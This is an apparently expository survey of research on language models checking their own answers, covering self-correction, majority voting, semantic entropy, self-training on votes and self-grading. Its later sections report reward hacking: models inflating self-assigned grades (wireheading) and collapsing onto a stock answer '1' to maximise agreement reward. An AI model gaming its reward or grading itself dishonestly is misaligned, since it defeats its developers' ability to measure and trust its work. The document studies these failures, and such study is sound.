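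Suppose an oil-industry think tank would endorse a carbon tax 10% of the time if the tax worked and 1% of the time if it did not. Suppose an environmental group would endorse it 95% of the time if it worked and 60% of the time if it did not. With these invented figures, the think tank's endorsement multiplies the odds that the tax works by 10, while the environmental group's multiplies them by only about 1.6. A model that ignored sources would lose this information.

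Loi limits such credit to cases where the source really made the statement and accepted a real sacrifice that makes it more trustworthy. Sol had some reason to doubt that an anti-war group had written a national-security argument, but that doubt does not make the reasoning worse. Loi therefore wants models to judge the argument's quality, the source's credibility and the attribution's plausibility separately, and to explain any connection they draw between them.

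Loi calls this approach "Liberal" and tests each norm by asking whether people committed to shared inquiry could reasonably reject it. Its eight principles include showing where claims come from, revising for good reasons but not under social pressure, and keeping the same judgement when only the framing changes. A defender of the Platonic policy could instead write fixed rules for when a source counts. Loi replies that nobody could list every case in advance, because how much people lose by breaking with their own side varies too much between institutions.

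Ignoring sources makes self-audit easier than Loi's approach does. If sources should never matter, any gap between two ratings of the same text is an error, and a model can find it by comparing the ratings. Under Loi's norms, a gap may be justified, and two systems that follow the norms may reach different ratings. To check itself, a model would have to judge what each group normally says and what its members stand to lose by saying something else, using expectations it learned in training. Loi warns that these expectations may be stereotypes, and wants models to state the basis for them so that people can challenge it.

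## Language models asked to review their own answers

The simplest way to have a language model review its own answer is to tell it to check the answer and try again. This looked promising in 2023, when three teams reported gains. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the model receives a signal about how its last attempt went, writes down what went wrong, and keeps those notes for the next attempt. Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer reported that their models improved by about 7% on school maths and 15% on common-sense questions after criticising their own work.

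### Who decides when to stop

Some of these gains came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. To see how much that mattered, Huang and colleagues gave models school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, with up to two rounds of review. In one version, the review ended as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, while in the other the model decided whether to keep its answer.

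| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping at the correct answer | One review, no correct answers | Two reviews, no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, maths | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

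With the correct answers, every score rose. Without them, every score fell.

Random guessing could produce most of this gain if the correct answers determined which responses to change. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If a model replaced each wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried, it would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. Its accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9% without any ability to judge its own work, because the procedure would never change a correct answer. By comparison, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

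Self-Refine had a different weakness. On one writing task, its feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague, and the reported score rose from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after reviewing its answer.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concluded that models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. When GPT-3.5 was asked to review its answers to maths problems, it kept about three quarters of them. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Changing the wording of the review prompt did not reverse this result.

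### When a review raises accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, w the share of right answers that the review spoils and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Take a model with a = 0.9, w = 0.05 and c = 0.3. Its review looks good, since the share it repairs is six times the share it spoils. But of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and only 100 are wrong, so the review spoils 45 and repairs 30. Accuracy falls to 0.885. A review helps only if

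c / w > a / (1 − a)

and here the right-hand side is 9. For a model that starts at 50%, it is only 1, and the same review would raise accuracy to 62.5%. The better a model already is, the more careful its review has to be.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) proposed measuring these two abilities separately, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended the idea to repeated reviews. If w and c stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the point at which losses and repairs balance:

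aw = (1 − a)c, so a = c / (c + w)

With the figures above, the limit is 85.7%. Accuracy rises towards this limit if it starts at 50% and falls towards it if it starts at 90%. If the model never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, w is 0 and the limit is 100%.

The assumption of constant rates is optimistic, because an error that comes from a faulty standard may survive any number of rounds. Constant rates imply that every wrong answer has some chance of being corrected in each round, so enough rounds would correct them all, at least temporarily.

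In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often open-weight models corrected wrong answers and how often they replaced right ones with wrong ones. On school maths, only 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were right. On review, it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 43%. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because 89% of its first answers were right and it had few errors to correct.

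Across 29 models, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a review of the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it the least. When given more forceful instructions to switch answers, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

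A model could avoid some of this damage by reviewing only the answers that need it. Zhang trained a separate program to predict whether a review would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that the test questions were fully separate from the ones used to build the program. The program also learned from answers that someone had already marked, so choosing which answers to review relied on outside help.

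### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can recognise the correct answer doesn't give it the first time. For some tasks, a good reply is that checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues chose several tasks with this in mind.

One task was the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition on a list is met. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one only requires going down the list. When five models reviewed their own answers, they removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

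The same model did much worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Its review spoiled 38% of its right answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. The formula shows why such different reviews had the effects they did:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (w) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | c / w | Ratio needed to help | Accuracy after |
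|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths (Zhang) | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading (Zhang) | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 0% | 73.7% | no limit | 3.1 | 93.6% |

Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each part of BBEH. Parts rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains, with a correlation of 0.65. Gains were small or negative on tasks such as recommending films, where a model has little to check its answer against.

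The prompt for a SAT problem contains the conditions that a correct answer must meet, so the model has to apply them accurately but doesn't have to decide what counts as a good solution. A model reviewing the opening migraine answer could correct "halves" in much the same way, by checking the reported figures. But the prompt contains nothing similar for deciding whether one study of 24 patients is enough.

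*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about self-correction. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on common sense, maths and programming. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 86.5% to 91.7% on school maths, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Reflexion without outside tools lowered the school maths average to 67.6%.

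The large gain on GPQA is hard to interpret. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the original prompt or the scoring, and the review may have made up for that problem, as Self-Refine's feedback did on the writing task. Each test also used only about 100 questions per set, and the paper's text and main table give different sizes for some gains.

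### A blind spot for one's own errors

A model can know enough to correct an error and still leave it uncorrected. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by putting the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", in either the user's message or the start of the model's reply. In the second case, the error was presented as the model's own writing, and the model continued from there. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

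Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. This is unsurprising, since people who write or grade example answers prefer polished ones. Datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can contain many such words. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after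 the error, with no extra training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average.

These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to treat what it has already written as settled, which is a poor standard of evidence for a system that has to check its own work. Experimenters found this habit by comparing two versions of a conversation, but a model reviewing a single answer has only one version.

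Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, attribute much of the failure to the chat format. Chat software labels each part of a conversation, for example as "user" or "assistant", and models learn to treat text differently depending on its label. The team planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the notes a model writes to itself while it works, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. They then presented the identical false step labelled as a user message, tool output or a stored memory entry.

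Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected a false step in 17% of maths problems when the step appeared only in the model's own notes. The rate rose to 70% when they repeated the step as a stored memory, but only to 23% when they repeated it inside the notes, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement. At least one of the new labels, such as stored memory, helped significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The researchers think that instruction training gives models plenty of practice at answering other people's claims but very little at singling out and rejecting a claim in their own notes.

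The new labels produced a better record of the error, which would be useful to a person reading the audit, but they did not clearly improve the final answers. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct final answer in 77% of these problems without the new label and in 80% with the memory label. Llama-3.3-70B went from explicitly rejecting none of the false steps to rejecting 87%, but its correct final answers fell from 70% to 57%. With only 30 problems in each test, neither change in final answers was statistically significant. In many cases, the models had recalculated correctly and ignored the false step without mentioning it.

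The way a claim is presented can also affect whether a model accepts it. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, it adopted a planted false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own notes, and at most 3% of the time when the claim came from outside. An instruction to trust the stored memory without checking it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

### Is the problem the format or a lack of ability?

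A planted error is one the model did not make. A model may be able to calculate that 5 × 16 is 80, and planting 96 in its notes tests whether it will use that ability. The model's own errors come from its learned knowledge and habits, which may be wrong.

Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because of some other obstacle that changing the speaker does not remove. Still, the contrast with the planted errors is large. The chat format is a good explanation of why models leave an obvious planted error alone, but so far it explains only a small part of their failure to correct the errors they make themselves.

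Another practical limit of relabelling is that somebody has to know which claim to relabel. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. Li gave three older models 500 school maths problems each, collected their wrong answers, and tested these abilities on those answers.

GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. Evidently a model can correct an answer by solving the problem again, without first recognising the error. The detection figures don't show whether a model can tell wrong answers from right ones, because Li tested the models only on wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. Nor do the correction figures show how often review would make a right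 answer wrong, so we can't tell whether reviewing all the answers would have raised accuracy.

Having a model point to its own error did not reliably help either. When GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku received their own guesses about where the error was, their repair rates fell to 15% and 13%. The number of answers DeepSeek repaired rose only from 5 to 8.

Li also reports that DeepSeek, the most accurate model, answered 94% of the problems correctly but repaired only 17% of its wrong answers, the smallest share of any model. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. They set the problem up wrongly, whereas weaker models make arithmetic mistakes. If this is right, self-review becomes less useful as models improve, because they make fewer errors (a rises) and repair a smaller share of them (c falls).

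The evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, although their ability to locate errors was itself in doubt. The transition counts from Stav and colleagues are mixed. On the open-ended part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of five models and repaired 9% of its errors, while the others repaired between 14% and 24%. On the multiple-choice part it repaired 25%, the second-highest share, and on SAT it repaired all of its errors.

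For small models, a lack of ability is the more likely explanation. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on maths and logic. After a wrong answer, each model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and some of that may have been luck, because a second attempt without a hint would also sometimes have succeeded. Many hints were too general or made no sense, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

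These models had the correct answers and the information that their own were wrong, but they usually could not produce useful advice from them. Labeling their reasoning differently would not give them that ability. We can infer little about much larger models from this result.

### Reasoning models that check without being asked

Reasoning models often pause partway through a problem to check a step or try another method. Developers train many of them by rewarding answers that match a known result, which gives the models practice at recovering from mistakes. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from the same errors in a user's message. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every planted error without a change of label.

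Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found much less correction in ordinary use. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark each point where a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after a model's first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, although a good audit would check the hard ones more.

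This doesn't conflict with Tsui's finding, because Kang and colleagues measured only what happened after the model had reached an answer. If a model corrects an error partway through a calculation, the correction counts towards its first answer. Confirming a correct answer is also the right thing to do. The study does show that these models seldom correct a wrong answer once they have reached it.

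Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They trained two models on worked solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on solutions with six answers scored about four percentage points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later corrections, so the examples of reflection seem to have improved the models' problem solving much more than their ability to correct their answers.

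Asking a reasoning model for a further review adds little. In the experiment by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended part of BBEH. Zhang reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216 on 1,319 maths problems. It repaired 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones. But it started with about 12 right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate had to be more than 12 times the spoiling rate to raise the score, and it was just under 11 times. A length limit cut short about half of its reasoning, so a longer review might have done better. All these models are at least several months behind the strongest current ones, which may check their work more effectively.

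### Slips, conflicts and faulty standards

Nearly all these experiments use questions with agreed answers, most of them in maths or logic. The models generally have sound standards of evidence for such questions and go wrong because they misread a problem, miscalculate or lack the skill to solve it. The experiments therefore mainly measure gaps in ability and how well a review catches slips.

Experiments that ask language models to review their own answers measure conflicts between standards only incidentally. GPT-3.5 may have abandoned so many correct answers on CommonSenseQA because one habit favored its first choice and another led it to find fault when asked to, but the scores are not enough to confirm this. A faulty standard would usually lead the model to keep a wrong answer after review, but so would a missing fact or a repeated misreading, and the experiments count all three together.

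*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to testing a faulty standard. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and hedged, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee asked six models to match each text to a writer's age and gender.

Several models seemed to treat formal writing as evidence that the writer was older. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials. Across all three texts, it reported an average confidence of 88% but was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time.

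Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, with 68 of its 114 mentioning stereotypes. This shows that a model can describe a fault fluently and still be among those most prone to it, so a person reading only the explanation might wrongly conclude that the audit had worked. It doesn't show that explaining an error fails to correct it, because every trial began a new conversation and the model had no access to its earlier explanations.

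It is also uncertain whether the standard is faulty. Lee chose three texts for which it gives the wrong answer, and formal writing may be a fair clue to age in most cases. In a further test, Lee told the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, which suggests it already had a better standard and needed a reminder to use it. The same sentence made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4, GPT-4o or Grok 4.5. Lee proposes giving a model the same texts in a new order, in the same conversation, after it has explained its mistake. New texts by other writers would be a better test, since the model could not remember the answers.

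## Majority votes and self-given grades

A language model can also check an answer by answering the question many times from scratch and counting how often each answer comes up. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, regardless of how each solution reached it. On GSM8K's school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

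The method relies on the same idea as Lewis's example of the witnesses. There are often several sound ways to reach the right answer, while mistaken solutions tend to reach different answers. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probability, but accuracy barely changed, at 74.1%. The model assigned about the same probability to each of its solutions, so their agreement was more informative than the probability of any one of them.

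### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five samples is then right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p, the chance that each independent vote is right, is 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%. Voting therefore reduces random error, but when systematic error makes each vote more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

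With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers get 10% of the votes each, the right answer wins. If a single wrong answer gets 40%, that answer wins, and taking more samples makes this result more certain.

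A model's average score doesn't show how much majority voting will help. Two models might both score 60% on a test of yes-or-no questions. If one has a 60% chance of being right on each question, taking the majority of 101 answers raises its score to about 98%. If the other is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its score stays at 60% however many answers it gives.

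Voting can even suppress a model's better standard. In the migraine example, suppose the model applies its faulty rule on 90% of runs and concludes that the extract works. On the other 10%, it takes into account that studies without a comparison group prove little. The vote discards those runs, though treating the disagreement as a warning would be more useful.

### Disagreement as a warning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They sampled ten answers to a question and had a language model decide which of them meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one answer. In its simplest version, the measure is

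semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

The team tested the measure by calculating how often it gave a wrong answer a higher value than a right one. Chance would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70, even with labelled examples in the prompt. So the spread of a model's answers was a better guide to its errors than its self-assessment.

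Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. They write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and that it is unsuited to some kinds of mistakes, including consistent errors learned from training data.

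Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined those consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on such errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This result is nearly inevitable, because answers with the same meaning have zero semantic entropy.

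They also found that as open models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked less well on self-consistent errors than on varying ones, with scores of 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.67 to 0.85. A small program that read the model's internal activity did better, at 0.75 to 0.86, but it had learned from answers someone had already marked. Adding evidence from a second model improved the results further.

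Some models repeat their errors much more often than others. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models factual questions three times each. Asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" every time. Among questions that a model got wrong on all three tries, the share with a repeated wrong answer ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated itself while Dream varied on 181 of these, and the reverse happened on only 17. Whether an error repeats therefore doesn't depend only on how difficult the question is.

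Some uncertainty may remain even when a model's sampled answers all agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, depending on the dataset, every sample had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of cases with a false answer. On six of seven datasets, the model's certainty about individual words was still typically lower in these cases than when it was right. But between 21% and 56% of the false answers looked more certain than the typical correct one. Models can also make confident errors despite having the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of the false answers that models gave in such cases.

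### Training a model on its own votes

Self-training can use the same votes to change the model's weights. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers a problem 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats.

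They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, without giving it the solutions. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. When they instead trained the same model on GPQA's science questions, its score on them fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the maths tests, the trained model's answers were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority votes. It had therefore done more than memorise those votes, and its majority votes had improved during training along with its individual answers.

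The gain on AIME is surprising because the first votes were right on only 37% of problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 8 are right and 46 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong label, but the 46 scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Overall, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

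That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only about 13% of the model's answers were right to begin with. A rule that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. When the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too, so the lucky hits limit the damage from bad labels but don't teach the model the right answer.

Some of the improvement may have come from better presentation. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest level of another maths test (26%) than on the middle level (36%), which suggests that its main problem wasn't a lack of mathematical knowledge. After training, it scored 71% on the easiest level, and its answers there were 73% shorter. If the model had often rambled or failed to state a clear answer, rewarding agreement would have corrected that habit without teaching it new mathematics.

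### How the reward rises while accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used nearly the same procedure on larger sets of problems and trained for longer. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while its reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer "1".

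To see how this can happen, start with a single problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect of one round of training. If a share p of the model's answers match the vote, a full update changes that share to

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1, and is larger when training lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by k. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

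Suppose k is 2 and the model faces two problems. On problem A, 45% of its answers are right and 40% agree on one wrong answer. On problem B, those shares are reversed. If the vote always picks the most common answer, the results are as follows:

| Round | Average reward on either problem | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 77% | 17% |
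| 3 | 0.87 | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 96% | 3% |

The rewards on the two problems are identical in every round, so the reward alone would not show a model that it was getting worse at problem B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

This process alone would not produce the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Problems like A would keep improving, and average accuracy would settle at the share of problems on which the right answer led from the start. For accuracy to fall to almost nothing, a bad habit has to spread from one problem to another. The likely sequence is:

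1. On easier problems, the right answer usually wins the vote, so reward and accuracy rise together.
2. On hard problems, the answers are scattered, and a stock answer such as "1" sometimes wins. Training then rewards it.
3. The same weights produce all the model's answers, so it starts to write "1" on other problems too, where it wins more votes and earns more reward.
4. Eventually "1" wins on problems that the model used to solve. The right answer now earns 0, and accuracy falls as agreement rises.

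The reward doesn't stop a model from giving the same answer to every problem. If a model tries to solve each problem and 70% of its answers match the vote, its average reward is 0.7, but if it always answers "1", its average reward is 1 because every answer matches the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model partway to this outcome. After training on majority votes, it worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

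### How far self-training can go

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and tuned each separately. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, while rewarding certainty about each word led it to repeat itself. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

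In another experiment, a model trained on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. This suggests that such training mostly strengthens existing preferences and seldom corrects them.

Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. They then chose 32 problems on which nearly all the first majority votes were wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, yet its scores on other maths tests improved. The mostly wrong labels can hardly have taught it correct mathematics, so this is further evidence that some of the gains come from general habits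 such as stating an answer clearly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that the method is fragile. Only a model already specialised in maths stayed stable under prolonged training on majority votes. All these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show how long a frontier model could train on its own votes before collapsing.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. Another was to take all the labels from the original model, so the votes could not shift during training. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how strongly the model's first answers agreed.

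Only early stopping uses an outside check. Fixed labels and easier problems keep training stable, but they leave the original model's consistent errors in place. The developers may also notice a collapse without knowing any correct answers, because the reward jumped just as the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. But a high reward alone is not enough to diagnose a collapse, because on the easy problems the reward quickly reached about 0.9 and accuracy held up.

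### Grades that a model gives itself

Developers can also ask a model to grade each of its answers and use the grade as the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether this encourages the model to inflate its grades. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding at the task. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. There were three versions of the training:

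| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | A score based on the reference answer |
| Honest | Yes | A score based on the reference answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its average reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but their measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. If honest work earns at most r, where r is less than 1, a model that always gives itself 1 earns at least 1 − r more than honest work would each time, however bad its answer is.

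Inflation, the gap between the average grade and the average measured score, was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Self-grading did not always stop the model from learning, since Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

The honest version matters most for self-audit, because the model graded its own work but gained nothing by inflating the grade. Its grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high, while its grades for arithmetic and film reviews were about right or too low. Africa and Ting attribute the gap on summaries to overconfidence. But they scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words, so part of the gap may come from the scoring method.

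Self-given grades can work when the answer is easy to check. In a study by He and colleagues, a model solved Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether each of its solutions was correct, and that verdict set the reward. Early in training, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found solutions that it wrongly approved, but they later recovered. The accuracy of a small instruction-trained model rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right, He and colleagues class this as an external reward. But the model still did the checking, so this report doesn't count it as an outside check.

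It may also help if the model under training cannot change the grader. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), each new version of a model learned from grades given by the previous version. Over two such rounds, the model's agreement with people about which answer was better rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. A model trained this way cannot raise its reward by giving itself a higher grade, though it can still learn to exploit faults in the earlier version's standards.

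### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model that judges its own work may also favour it over other models' work, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues reported an early test of this in 2024, using summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out a weakness in such tests: a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Against a much weaker model, it could correctly choose its own answer every time.

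*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addresses this problem by using questions with known answers, including maths problems. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose two models each judge 100 pairs of answers, in which one answer is their own and exactly one is right. These figures are invented:

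| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is right, and the model chooses it | 80 of 80 | 40 of 40 |
| Own answer is wrong, but the model chooses it | 12 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| Total times it chooses its own answer | 92 | 58 |
| Share of its own wrong answers that it prefers | 60% | 30% |

The strong model makes fewer bad choices overall, 12 compared with 18, but it misses 60% of its own errors, which a self-audit is meant to catch.

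A model might prefer its own wrong answer because it recognises its own style, or because it judges the answer by the same faulty standard that produced it. An experimenter could separate these causes by having the model judge another model's answer that relies on the same standard. Suppose a model prefers its own claim that the migraine extract works to another model's answer pointing out that the study had no comparison group. If the faulty standard is responsible, the model should prefer the claim just as strongly when a different model has written it in different words.

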